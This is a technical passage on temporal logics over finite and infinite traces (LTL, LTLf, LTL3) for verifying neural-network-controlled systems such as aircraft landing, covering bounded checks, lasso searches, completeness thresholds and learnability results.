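which means that ψ follows within time τ whenever φ occurs. In one of its examples, a machine that detects a malfunction must inform the user within 11 time units. For landing, □((low ∧ ¬stable) → ◇≤20 goaround) gives the crew two seconds to start a go-around on every approach the aircraft ever makes. This is still a safety property, since any violation is visible after two seconds. But it has no finite horizon, so proving it takes an invariant, with a clock as in the toy loop.

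The earlier objection to □◇≤n ground relied on flights that grow longer without limit, which no real aircraft has the fuel for. If n is the length of the longest flight that the fuel allows, □◇≤n ground rules out no behavior that an operator would want to keep.

When disturbances are random, a time-bounded requirement can include a probability. The aircraft from the previous section, which lands on each approach with probability 1/2, can miss any deadline. However, the chance of 20 go-arounds in a row is (1/2)^20, slightly less than one in a million, so the aircraft lands within 20 approaches with a probability above 99.9999 per cent. An operator can check whether there is enough fuel on board for 20 approaches, but can't work out how much fuel to carry from a requirement that the aircraft land "eventually" with probability 1.

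## The case for trajectories that end

A landing is over when the aircraft has stopped on the runway. Full LTL requires the model to keep the stopped aircraft there forever, and a bounded formula requires someone to choose a number of steps in advance. A third option is to treat the landing as an episode, a finite trajectory with a last state. Episodes can have different lengths. In the model with braking, a 3-degree descent from 30 metres ends at step 354 and one from 50 metres ends at step 507, but the same formula applies to both.

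De Giacomo and Vardi studied LTL over finite trajectories, which they call LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Researchers use LTLf for activities that are supposed to finish. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) applies it to business processes, in which every case should reach an end state. Researchers also use it in automated planning, where a plan has finitely many actions.

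For landings, the main advantage is that a recording of a finished episode is enough to decide whether any formula holds. Over infinite trajectories, no recording can show that □ground holds, because the aircraft could still take off after the recording stops. In LTLf, □ground covers only the steps up to the last state, and the recording contains all of them.

### What changes at the last state

LTLf evaluates formulas on a finite trajectory x(0), …, x(n). ◇φ is true at step t if φ is true at some step from t to n, and □φ is true if φ is true at every step from t to n. The formula ψ U φ requires φ to become true by step n. Conditions on a single state keep their meaning from LTL, as do ¬, ∧ and ∨.

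"Next" is harder, because the last state has no next state. LTLf therefore has two versions:

- ○φ ("strong next") is true at t if t < n and φ is true at t+1.
- ●φ ("weak next") is true at t if t = n or φ is true at t+1.

At the last state, ○φ is false and ●φ is true, whatever φ is. The formula ●φ is equivalent to ¬○¬φ. Over infinite trajectories, ○φ and ●φ are also equivalent to each other, so ordinary LTL needs only one of the two operators.

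Choosing the wrong version of the next operator can reverse a requirement. Suppose an engineer writes "once on the ground, the aircraft stays there" as □(ground → ○ground). If an episode ends on the ground, *ground* is true at the last state and ○ground is false, so the formula is false. It holds only for episodes in which the aircraft never touches the ground. The correct formula is □(ground → ●ground).

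The landing formula needs the strong version:

air U (air ∧ soft ∧ ○(ground ∧ zone ∧ □ground)).

With ● in place of ○, this would be true of any episode that ends in the air with a gentle pitch, such as a simulation that stops at an altitude of 20 metres.

### "Stopped" at the end of an episode

Over infinite trajectories, □◇p and ◇□p are different requirements. In LTLf, both mean that p is true in the last state.

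On a trajectory that ends, □◇p and ◇□p are each true exactly when p is true in the last state. □◇p requires ◇p to be true in the last state, and since no states follow it, p must be true there. Conversely, if p is true in the last state, ◇p is true at every step. ◇□p requires p to be true from some step through to the end, which includes the last state, and the last state alone is enough. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, write the equivalence for ◇□p as ◇□φ = ◇(last ∧ φ), where *last* is true only in the last state.

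In the descent from 50 metres, the aircraft stops (v ≤ 0) at step 507. The formulas □◇(v ≤ 0) and ◇□(v ≤ 0) are both true if the episode ends there, but both are false if it ends one step earlier, when the aircraft is still rolling at 0.2 m/s.

The rule for ending an episode therefore matters as much as the formula. If the simulator ends every episode as soon as the aircraft stops, even the weaker formula ◇(v ≤ 0) is equivalent to the other two, and an aircraft that would have released its brakes and rolled away passes all three. To catch this, the simulator has to keep running for a while after the aircraft stops.

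A common alternative to LTLf is to repeat the last state forever and use ordinary LTL, as the absorbing landed state did earlier. The two approaches always agree on formulas without "next", because repeating a state adds nothing that ◇, □ or U could detect. They differ on "next". With the last state repeated, ○ground is true at the end if the aircraft is on the ground there. Bauer and Haslum examine this approach for planning in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* and show that it preserves all the equivalences of ordinary LTL, so ○ and ● remain interchangeable.

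Other ways of extending an episode can change whether a formula is true. Artale and colleagues discuss a convention from planning in which, after the episode, an "end" event is true forever and every other basic condition is false. An aircraft that has landed then no longer counts as on the ground, so □ground is true of the episode but false of its extension.

De Giacomo and Vardi also point out that LTLf cannot express some patterns. For example, no LTLf formula can require a warning light to be on at every even step while leaving the odd steps free. Their extension, LDLf, adds regular expressions, which can describe such patterns.

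### Landings that never end

LTLf applies only to trajectories that end, so a check can miss a failure in which the aircraft never lands. In the toy loop with the 10-metre updraft, the aircraft hovers at 35 metres forever, so its trajectory has no last state and is not an episode. If a check covers only finished episodes, this loop passes every requirement, including "the aircraft lands", because it has no finished episodes that could fail. A separate proof must therefore show that every trajectory ends, using a ranking function or a deadline.

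In their model of a neural-network-controlled system, Clavière and colleagues define a set T of target states, in which the system has completed its mission, and a separate set E of erroneous states. When a trajectory enters T, its state becomes ⊥ ("terminated"). They also choose a time τ by which they expect every trajectory to have terminated.

Their analysis encloses the reachable states in boxes and moves the boxes forward one control period at a time. If a box lies entirely inside T at the end of a period, the analysis stops following it. If no boxes remain by time τ and none has touched E, the system is safe until it terminates. This also proves that every trajectory terminates, since every box has ended inside T.

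For a landing, T could be "stopped on the runway", E could contain every position beyond the end of the runway, and τ could be 60 seconds. The analysis checks for termination only at the end of each control period, so it can miss a trajectory that passes through T in between. Clavière and colleagues consider this acceptable if the system tends to stay in T once it gets there. This is true of an aircraft stopped with its brakes on, but not if T is a thin band of altitudes that the aircraft descends through.

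The choice of τ needs care. In the paper's ACAS Xu example, an encounter lasts while an intruder is within 8,000 feet of the protected aircraft. The aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and τ is 20 seconds. If the intruder starts directly to the right, on a course that converges with the aircraft's by 9 degrees, and neither aircraft turns, the intruder stays within 8,000 feet for about 74 seconds. An analysis up to τ covers only the first 20 seconds.

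If a go-around ends one episode and starts another, a proof about single approaches covers the second approach only if that approach begins in an initial state the proof assumed.

### Formulas that a finite run can settle

Some LTL formulas can be checked without a last state, because a finite initial part of an infinite trajectory is enough to make them true. For example, once the aircraft has touched down in the zone, nothing that happens later can make air U (ground ∧ zone) false. An initial part that guarantees a formula in this way is called a good prefix, and a formula is co-safe if every trajectory that satisfies it has one. The formula ◇(v ≤ 0) is co-safe, but ◇□(v ≤ 0) is not, since the aircraft could always start moving again.

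*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) uses co-safe formulas to chain neural controllers. The method starts with several trained networks, each meant to steer a drone to a different region, and searches for an order in which to run them so that the drone completes a task from every initial state in a given set.

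They define co-safe formulas as those without "always". Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Their grammar allows negation anywhere, so ¬◇air counts as co-safe even though it means the same as □ground. The definition works if negation applies only to conditions on a single state, as it does in all their examples.

The method translates the formula into a finite automaton that tracks progress through the task. For "visit region 1, then region 2", the automaton moves forward when the drone reaches region 1 and again when it reaches region 2. Each move is a reach-avoid problem. The method over-approximates the set of states the drone could be in at each step. It accepts a move if these sets stay in the permitted area until some step H, when the whole set lies inside the target region. The set at step H becomes the initial set for the next network. If one route through the automaton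 fails, the method tries another.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with six state variables, using networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons:

- In the first test, the drone had to visit two regions in either order and avoid two obstacles. The method found a verified sequence in which each network runs for three steps.
- In the second, reaching either region was enough, but one network had been trained on only 100 data points instead of 16,000. The method could not show that this network reaches its region, so it chose the other one, which arrives after six steps.
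- In the third, the drone had to visit region 1 before region 2. The method found no valid sequence.

The third test gives stronger evidence of failure than the second. In the second, the poorly trained network might still work, because the over-approximated sets may have been too large to show it. In the third, an entire over-approximated set lay inside region 2 before the drone had reached region 1. That set contains every state the drone could be in, so the network for region 1 definitely fails from the given initial states. Another combination of networks might still succeed.

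Like the backward version of reach-avoid in the first section, this rule requires trajectories from all initial states to arrive at the same step, so it rejects some good controllers. For example, with the specification ◇ground and 3-degree descents from heights between 30 and 50 metres, the lowest aircraft lands at step 229 and the highest at step 382. Between those steps, the set lies only partly inside the target region, so the method rejects a controller that always lands. It would accept the controller only if the initial heights were within about 13 centimetres of each other, which is how far the aircraft descends in one step. This example meets the conditions under which Wang and colleagues call their method complete, so their claim needs the further assumption that all trajectories arrive at the same step.

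The follow-up paper *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to systems that have random but bounded disturbances and whose physics may be known only through a simulator. The chain of networks must then complete the task with probability 1. The researchers also tested the controllers on real ground robots under conditions missing from the model, such as slippery floors.

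### A landing cut off at 20 metres

A simulation can also stop before the landing is over, for example because it reaches a time limit. Its final state is then just the point where the data stop. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, distinguish such partial trajectories from completed ones. They study LTL₃, which gives a partial trajectory one of three verdicts:

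- *True* if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula.
- *False* if no infinite continuation satisfies it.
- *Unknown* otherwise.

Suppose the descent from 50 metres, starting 600 metres before the threshold, is cut off at step 229, when the aircraft is at an altitude of 20 metres. LTLf treats this as the end of the episode, while LTL₃ allows for what might follow:

| Formula | LTLf | LTL₃ |
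| --- | --- | --- |
| ◇(h ≤ 30) | true | true |
| □(h ≥ 30) | false | false |
| ◇≤200 ground | false | false |
| ◇≤600 ground | false | unknown |
| ◇ground | false | unknown |
| □(z ≤ 3000) | true | unknown |

Because the aircraft had not finished landing, using LTLf here would lead to the wrong conclusions that it failed to land and that it stayed within the runway limit.

De Giacomo and colleagues combine both kinds of information in four verdicts. At the cut-off, ◇ground is "temporarily violated", because it is false so far but could still become true, and □(z ≤ 3000) is "temporarily satisfied". The other two verdicts are "permanently violated" and "permanently satisfied".

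They also let one requirement depend on the verdict for another. For example, (air ∧ z ≤ 823) U (ground ∧ zone) becomes permanently violated if the aircraft is still in the air beyond 823 metres. A second requirement could then make a go-around mandatory.

Like the definition of liveness, LTL₃ allows continuations that are physically impossible. If an aircraft is 20 metres up at step 229, ◇≤230 ground is still unknown, even though the aircraft moves only 2.5 metres per step and can't land in time. Some formulas, such as ◇□ground, remain unknown however long the run is, because an aircraft on the ground could take off and an aircraft in the air could land and stay there.

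The verdict for a compound formula does not always follow from the verdicts for its parts. At the cut-off, □air and ◇ground are both unknown, but □air ∨ ◇ground is true, because every aircraft either stays in the air forever or lands at some point. Earlier researchers had concluded that no step-by-step definition of LTL₃ was possible. Amjad and colleagues found one by working with sets of trajectories instead of single verdicts. For each formula, they define the set of trajectories on which it is true however they continue, and the set on which it is false however they continue. For an "or", they combine the "true" sets of both parts and add every trajectory whose continuations all end up in the combined set.

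### How people misread temporal formulas

All these languages depend on people writing the formula they mean. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand ordinary LTL, after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, which helped them find likely errors. They then tested three more groups on translating formulas into English and English into formulas:

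| Group | Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

In a third task, participants decided whether a given trajectory satisfied a formula. The questions were about coloured lights or the parts of a locomotive. The 2022 group explained their reasoning aloud, which helped the researchers distinguish misunderstandings from slips.

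The figures for researchers are less certain, because each translated only two sentences into LTL. All the students took the same course at one university, and participants worked without a tool that could have exposed their mistakes. Even so, the researchers, who had all used or studied LTL before, got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) later extended this work to LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL. It tested three groups who already knew LTL on LTLf, and novices on LTL, and found mistakes even among experts.

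Some of the errors from 2022 would do little harm in a landing formula. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 thought that ψ U φ could be true even if φ never happens. Someone who reads air U ground this way might add ◇ground to require a landing, which is redundant but harmless.

Leaving out □ is more dangerous, and it was the most common error in writing formulas. Without □, the go-around rule becomes (low ∧ ¬stable) → goaround, which applies only to step 0. If the approach starts above 500 feet, *low* is false at that step, so the formula is true whatever the aircraft does afterwards.

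In another error, two students and two researchers wrote "x and y" where they needed "x and next y", which put both conditions on the same step when the second should come one step later. In the landing formula, writing soft ∧ ground instead of soft ∧ ○ground would check the pitch one step too late, the same mistake that earlier allowed a steep dive to pass the check.

Twelve students in 2021, three in 2022 and two formal-methods researchers also assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. One researcher, asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one state, answered ◇(red ∧ ○□¬red). This is also true if the light flashes several times before going out for good, because "eventually" can refer to the last flash. An engineer who makes the same mistake might write "the first touchdown is soft" as ◇(air ∧ soft ∧ ○ground), which is also true of an aircraft that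 hits the runway hard, bounces and then comes down gently.

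## What a bounded check shows about an unbounded requirement

A check up to step k gives a verdict on the first k steps, but many requirements have no last step. How much the verdict is worth depends on the operator:

| Result of the bounded check | What follows without the bound |
| --- | --- |
| ◇≤k p is true of every trajectory | ◇p is true of every trajectory |
| ◇≤k p is false of some trajectory | Nothing |
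| □≤k p is true of every trajectory | Nothing |
| □≤k p is false of some trajectory | □p is false of that trajectory |

The toy loop and the loop with the 10-metre updraft both fail ◇≤3 (h ≤ 0). The aircraft lands one step later in the first and never in the second, so failing the bounded check does not show whether the aircraft eventually lands. With "always", passing the bounded check does not show that the unbounded requirement holds. Level flight from the threshold satisfies □≤1200 (z ≤ 3000) and then passes the end of the runway at step 1201.

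The two useful rows hold because ◇≤k p implies ◇p, and □p implies □≤k p. In general, showing that a bounded formula holds proves the requirement if the formula implies the requirement, and showing that the formula fails refutes the requirement if the requirement implies the formula.

### Until and release

The formula ψ R φ, read "ψ releases φ", requires φ to be true up to and including the first step at which ψ is true, or forever if ψ never becomes true. For example, (v ≤ 0) R (z ≤ 3000) requires the aircraft to stay within the runway limit until it has stopped.

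Hosseini and colleagues tabulate which formulas their methods can settle. Here are the rows for bounded paths and for lassos, which the next subsection explains. "Yes" means that the method settles some cases and returns "unknown" in the rest:

| Method | Verdict | ψ R φ | □φ | ψ U φ | ◇φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded paths | Satisfied | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bounded paths | Violated | yes | yes | yes | no |
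| Lasso | Satisfied | no | no | no | no |
| Lasso | Violated | yes | no | yes | yes |

Bounded paths can both prove and refute an "until", but proof and refutation need different bounded formulas. To prove ψ U φ, it is enough to show that ψ U≤k φ holds, because the bounded formula implies the unbounded one. For example, the 3-degree descent from 50 metres satisfies (air ∧ z ≤ 3000) U≤382 (ground ∧ zone).

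The same formula with a bound of 300 is false because the aircraft is still in the air at step 300, but this doesn't refute the unbounded version. A bounded check refutes the unbounded version only if the run violates the weaker formula (ψ U≤k φ) ∨ □≤k ψ, which allows φ to become true after step k as long as ψ has been true so far. The aircraft that hits the grass short of the threshold violates even this formula.

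A bounded check can also prove or refute release, ψ R φ. It proves the formula if φ stays true up to and including a step at which ψ is true. In the 50-metre descent, the aircraft stops 511 metres past the threshold at step 507, so a check up to that step proves (v ≤ 0) R (z ≤ 3000) for the whole infinite trajectory. A bounded check refutes release if φ fails and ψ has not been true at any earlier step. The aircraft that touches down at 2,900 metres is still rolling at 15 m/s when it passes the 3,000-metre mark 50 steps later, which refutes the requirement. If an aircraft is still moving and within the limit at step k, a check up to step k neither proves nor refutes the requirement.

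Hosseini and colleagues' proof of these entries swaps ψ and φ in the bounded version of release. As printed, that version would require the aircraft to be stationary from step 0. The table entries are correct.

### Nested formulas

The earlier comparison of four trajectories showed that □≤100 ◇≤10 ground can be true when □◇ground is false, and false when □◇ground is true. Neither formula implies the other, so a bounded check of this form can neither prove nor disprove □◇ground. The same applies to ◇□ground.

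Hosseini and colleagues checked both kinds of formula in a simulation where two or four agents have to spread out over landmarks. With p for "the first agent is within 0.1 of a landmark" and t up to 9, they report that ◇≤t □≤t p is true and □≤t ◇≤t p is false. Both results cannot be right for the same t, because the first formula implies the second. If the first is true, p holds throughout some window of t + 1 steps that starts at step t or earlier. Every other window of that length starting by step t overlaps this one, so p is true at least once in each. The paper describes the two properties in words in the opposite order, so the formulas were probably swapped in print. If so, the agent comes within 0.1 of a landmark in every window but does not stay there for a whole window, and what it does after the last window is unknown.

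### Lassos

A finite search can refute ◇p by finding a lasso, which is a trajectory that returns to an earlier state without p ever having been true. A deterministic loop will then repeat the same steps forever, so p never becomes true. With disturbances the loop may not repeat them, but one possible violating trajectory is enough to refute ◇p. In the updraft loop, the search finds a lasso at step 1, when the height is 35 metres again.

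A lasso requires the whole state to repeat, including any memory in the network, so adding variables to the model can remove lassos. An aircraft in a holding pattern returns to the same position, height and heading, but if the state also includes fuel, no state ever repeats.

A lasso is a single trajectory, so it can't prove that all trajectories meet a requirement. This is why the table has "no" entries in its "satisfied" row. A lasso does refute ψ U φ if φ is false in every state along it.

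The table's entry for □φ is "no" even under "violated". If φ is a condition on a single state, one bad state refutes □φ, so no lasso is needed. If φ is itself temporal, however, the entry is too pessimistic. A lasso refutes □◇ground if its repeating part stays in the air, and it refutes ◇□ground if its repeating part contains at least one step in the air.

The proof behind the "yes" for release has a gap. For ψ R φ, Hosseini and colleagues first look for a lasso on which ψ is never true, then check whether φ can fail within some number of steps. The two results may come from different trajectories. Take the requirement that thrust reversers stay off up to and including touchdown, or *ground* R *off*. Suppose one aircraft circles forever with its reversers off, and another lands and opens its reversers a second later. Both satisfy the requirement, but the method combines the first aircraft's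 failure to land with the second's open reversers and reports a violation. If both results come from one trajectory, the violation is genuine, but then a bounded check finds it without a lasso.

### A lasso search that mixes trajectories

The same confusion affects the lasso search itself. To refute ◇p, the algorithm in the paper works with sets of states:

1. Let P(0) be the set of initial states in which p is false.
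2. Let P(t) be the set of states that the loop can reach in one step from P(t−1) and in which p is false.
3. If P(t) has a state in common with an earlier set P(t′), report that the system violates ◇p.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that a common state x gives a trajectory that is in x at step t′ and again at step t. This doesn't follow, because one trajectory may be in x at step t′ and a different one at step t.

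A counterexample is x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 with initial states from 0 to 1 and the target x ≥ 100. P(0) is the interval from 0 to 1, and P(1) is the interval from 1 to 2. Both contain x = 1, so the algorithm reports a violation at its first step. Yet every trajectory reaches the target within 100 steps. The trajectory from 0 reaches x = 1 after one step and another trajectory starts there, but no trajectory visits it twice.

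The algorithm fails in the same way on the toy landing loop. The initial heights range from 30 to 40 metres and the heights after one step range from 20 to 30, so the two sets overlap at 30 metres. Because of this overlap, the algorithm reports that some aircraft never lands, although every aircraft lands by step 4.

Hosseini and colleagues warn that the algorithm needs exact sets, because over-approximated sets could overlap where the real ones don't. But the sets in both examples are exact, so exactness alone doesn't prevent false reports.

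The repair is to search for a single trajectory. A solver gets variables for the states x(0), …, x(t) and three constraints: each state follows from the one before, p is false in all of them, and x(t) = x(t′). In the counting example, the last constraint becomes x(0) + t = x(0) + t′, which has no solution. The exact encoding that Hosseini and colleagues use for bounded formulas already has variables for every step, so the repair needs only one more equation.

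The extended version of the paper by Hosseini and colleagues contains the same algorithm and argument, so their claim that its "violated" verdicts are always genuine is wrong for the algorithm as published. This matters for their pendulum experiment, where "violated" verdicts on "the pendulum eventually reaches the top" come from this algorithm. The "satisfied" verdicts come from bounded checks and are unaffected.

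The published verdicts may still be correct. The paper doesn't specify whether the program used a single set of variables for both steps. If it did, its search was correct. The networks in the experiment also have memory, which must match too for two sets to overlap, so an accidental overlap is less likely but still possible.

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, check □C by testing whether C itself is an inductive invariant, without a lasso search. The printed algorithm returns "true" or "false", but they claim only that "true" is reliable. A "false" means that C is not an inductive invariant, but the requirement may still hold, as it does for the aircraft that stays within 10 metres of its glide path.

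Even a correct lasso search can miss violations. A controller that halves the height at every step violates ◇(h ≤ 0), but the height never repeats, so the search finds no loop and returns "unknown" at every depth.

### Completeness thresholds

In a model with finitely many states, every trajectory eventually repeats a state, so bounded checks with a long enough horizon can prove or refute unbounded requirements. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) calls such a horizon a completeness threshold and defines it as a number k such that if the formula holds on all initial stretches of up to k steps, it holds on all infinite trajectories. According to *Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* (2012), a completeness threshold always exists for LTL.

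Suppose an aircraft waits at level 10 of a holding stack, where level 0 is the ground. At each step it moves to any lower level, and once on the ground it stays there. It can reach every lower level in one step, so a check of □p up to step 1 proves □p. Proving ◇ground requires a check up to step 10, because the slowest descent goes down one level at a time. Thus ◇≤9 ground is false and ◇≤10 ground is true.

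*Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) gives the general rule. For □p, the threshold is the model's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of states. For ◇p, it is the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest path that repeats no state. A trajectory that avoids p for longer than the recurrence diameter must contain a lasso. In the holding stack, the diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is 10.

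The same paper described computing thresholds for arbitrary LTL formulas as an open problem. It gave a bound for abstract models of one class of systems, in which each event waits for the latest of several earlier ones, as in a railway timetable. These systems eventually become periodic, and the number of steps before that happens, plus the length of one period, is a sufficient bound for every LTL formula over the model.

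Thresholds can be too large to use. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that the obvious upper bound is exponential in the number of bits in the state. A landing model with three 32-bit variables has 2^96 states, or about 8 × 10^28. Finding the smallest threshold is generally as hard as checking the unbounded requirement directly.

*Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters of only 1 to 8 for published synchronous distributed algorithms. The method for finding a diameter tries successive numbers and uses a solver to check whether each one is the diameter. It stops if it finds a bound, but it is not guaranteed to find one. Without a threshold, one can still raise k until a counterexample appears, which *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls a partial decision procedure.

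A loop with real-valued states has infinitely many possible states, and there may be no single horizon long enough to check every □p. The counting loop, for example, first violates □(x ≤ N) at step N, so a bounded check misses the violation whenever N is larger than the horizon. A usable horizon then has to be derived from the loop's dynamics.

### A horizon from steady progress

The ranking functions described earlier give such a horizon. If a ranking function V falls by at least d per step and is 0 or less only at the target, the horizon k is V(0)/d, rounded up, where V(0) is the largest initial value of V. In the counting loop, V = 100 − x and d = 1, so k = 100.

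For a landing, V can be h − 0.1. If a proof shows that the controller always makes the aircraft descend at 2 degrees or more, each step lowers the aircraft by at least 2.5 × sin 2°, or 0.087 metres. An aircraft that starts at 50 metres is then on the ground by step 572.

Every trajectory has its first step on the ground by step 572, which proves ◇ground. This bound is also useful for other formulas. For example, a bounded check up to step 572 settles air U (ground ∧ zone), because the formula is true if the aircraft touches down in the zone and false otherwise.

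### When one deadline covers every initial state

Even if every trajectory eventually reaches the target, there may be no single k by which all of them have done so. Each initial state has its own arrival time, and because there are infinitely many initial states, these times could grow without limit. The derivation below is the author's own and uses standard facts about compact sets.

Let g be one step of a deterministic closed loop, with the network included. Assume three things:

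- g is continuous, so states that are close enough together have next states that are close together.
- The set of initial states is compact. For lists of real numbers this means bounded and including its boundary, such as all heights from 30 to 40 metres with both ends included.
- The target G is open, so every state in G has some room around it that also lies in G. The condition h < 0.1 is open, and h ≤ 0.1 is not.

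For each step t, let U(t) be the set of initial states whose trajectories are in G at step t. If a trajectory is in G at step t, then G also contains all states sufficiently close to the trajectory's state at that step. By continuity, trajectories from sufficiently close initial states are also in G at step t, so U(t) is open within the set of initial states. Every trajectory reaches G at some step, so the sets U(0), U(1), U(2), … together cover all initial states. Because the set of initial states is compact, finitely many of these sets cover it. Let k be the largest step among them. Every trajectory then reaches G by step k, so the loop satisfies ◇≤k G.

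In the toy loop with target h < 0.1, U(3) contains the initial heights from 30 up to but not including 30.1 metres, and U(4) contains all the initial heights, so k = 4.

Bounded checks are therefore more useful than the first table suggests. If a tool can decide every bounded formula exactly, as is possible for the piecewise-linear loops of Hosseini and colleagues, it can try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under the three assumptions, this search will end with a proof if ◇G is true, but it may run forever if ◇G is false.

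The derivation does not show how large k is. Suppose each step doubles x and the target is x > 1/2. If the initial states lie between 0.001 and 1/2, the slowest trajectory takes 9 steps to reach the target. If they lie between 0.000001 and 1/2, it takes 19. If the initial set includes 0, the trajectory from 0 stays there, so ◇(x > 1/2) is false.

Suppose f jumps at 0, with f(0) = 1, f(x) = 2x for x in (0, 1/2], and f(x) = 1 for x above 1/2. Let the initial states range from 0 to 1/2. The trajectory from 0 reaches the target in one step, and every other trajectory reaches it by doubling. However, the trajectory from 1/2^n takes n steps, so no single k is large enough for all of them. The initial set is compact and the target is open, so the only condition that fails is continuity, at x = 0.

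The target also has to be open. Suppose each step takes x to the smaller of 2x and 1, the initial states range from 0 to 1, and the target is the closed set "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1". This loop is continuous, and every trajectory reaches the target, since 0 is already in it and any positive x doubles until it reaches 1. But the trajectory from 1/2^n again takes n steps, so no single bound works for all initial states.

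### Cameras and other sources of jumps

A ReLU network is continuous, but the camera image it receives may jump even as the aircraft moves smoothly. In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing system, the image is made of black and white pixels. Each pixel flips from black to white at an exact aircraft position, so the network's input jumps there, and its command can jump too. A network that picks one advisory from a list, as in ACAS Xu, has the same problem wherever the chosen advisory changes. For such loops, "every aircraft eventually lands" does not by itself guarantee one deadline that holds for all aircraft. A progress bound still guarantees one, because it doesn't require continuity.

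Another remedy is to change the model so that, exactly where a pixel flips, the next state can come from either side of the jump. If every trajectory of the changed model reaches G, and one step can't carry a bounded set of states arbitrarily far, then all trajectories reach G by some common step k. Otherwise, for every k, some trajectory would stay out of G through step k. By compactness, a subsequence of these trajectories would converge at every step, and its limit would be a trajectory of the changed model that never enters G. In the doubling example, the changed model allows 0 to stay at 0 as well as jump to 1. This adds the trajectory 0, 0, 0, …, which violates the requirement, so a verifier would find the problem. The same argument covers continuous loops whose disturbances come from a compact set.

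### What finite data can add

A simulation run checks a bounded part of one trajectory, so it can refute □p or show that this trajectory satisfies ◇p. If the simulator is deterministic and exposes its whole state, a run can also refute ◇p by returning to an earlier state before p has ever held, because the trajectory will then repeat the same loop forever (a lasso).

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when such data are enough to choose a controller. Their learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and can only sample transitions. It must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a controller whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that this is possible exactly when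 some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula. So ◇≤600 ground is learnable in this sense, but ◇ground and □(z ≤ 3000) are not.

Their explanation, adapted here to aircraft, uses two environments that look alike. A circling aircraft has two autopilot modes. At each step in the first environment, mode A lands it with probability p, and mode B sends it away forever with probability p. Otherwise it keeps circling. The second environment swaps the modes. In either environment, the mode that can land the aircraft satisfies ◇ground with probability 1, and the other mode satisfies it with probability 0.

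If each sampled step has probability p of showing a departure from circling, the chance that N samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million and 10,000 samples, that is about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the learner can only guess which mode is right. More samples don't produce a guarantee, because p could be smaller still. The requirement "never sent away" has the same problem, even though it is a safety property.

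A deadline of 600 steps removes the problem. When p is one in a million, even the right mode lands the aircraft in time with a probability of at most 0.0006, so choosing the wrong mode lowers the chance of success by no more than that. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the right mode can be identified from a moderate number of samples.

The theorem is about choosing a controller, but the example also applies to testing a finished one. Someone who tests a single mode and sees only circling can't tell whether it lands every aircraft or none.

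Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. If an engineer knows that p is at least 0.001, 6,905 samples give a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing a departure, which identifies the right mode. The lower bound on p serves the same purpose as the minimum progress d above, and it must come from knowledge of the system, not from the samples. Yang and colleagues also mention methods that report a confidence interval instead of a guarantee, though in the worst case the interval is too wide to be informative.

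Many algorithms nevertheless train controllers on unbounded LTL formulas. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), they translate the formula into an automaton that generates rewards, with additional numerical settings. The controller that earns the most reward is guaranteed to be the best one for the formula only as those settings approach a limit that no training run can reach. At any fixed settings, the controller that earns the most reward may not be the one most likely to land the aircraft.

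## What can be decided, and what it costs

The previous section described a search that tries the deadlines k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and may run forever if some aircraft never lands. No algorithm can avoid this problem in every case. Hosseini and colleagues state two theorems about piecewise-linear closed loops, in which finitely many linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe the physics, the network and the initial states. Loops with ReLU networks qualify if their physics can be described this way. The first theorem is that bounded formulas are decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer to whether the loop satisfies the formula. The second is that no such algorithm exists for full LTL.

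### Bounded formulas

A bounded formula up to step t becomes a finite problem in three moves:

1. Rewrite the formula as a combination of inequalities, each about the state at one fixed step.
2. Introduce separate variables for every step from 0 to t, with constraints that make each state follow from the one before.
3. Add the negation of the formula and ask a solver for a solution. A solution is a violating trajectory. If there is none, the loop satisfies the formula.

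If one step needs m variables, t steps need at most (t + 1)·m, so the problem grows only linearly with the horizon.

In the toy landing loop, suppose *gate* means 12 ≤ h ≤ 22 and the initial height is between 30 and 40 metres. To check the formula ◇≤2 gate, the solver searches for heights h(0), h(1) and h(2) that are all outside the gate. It finds none, because aircraft that start at 32 metres or below are in the gate at step 1, and the others are in it at step 2.

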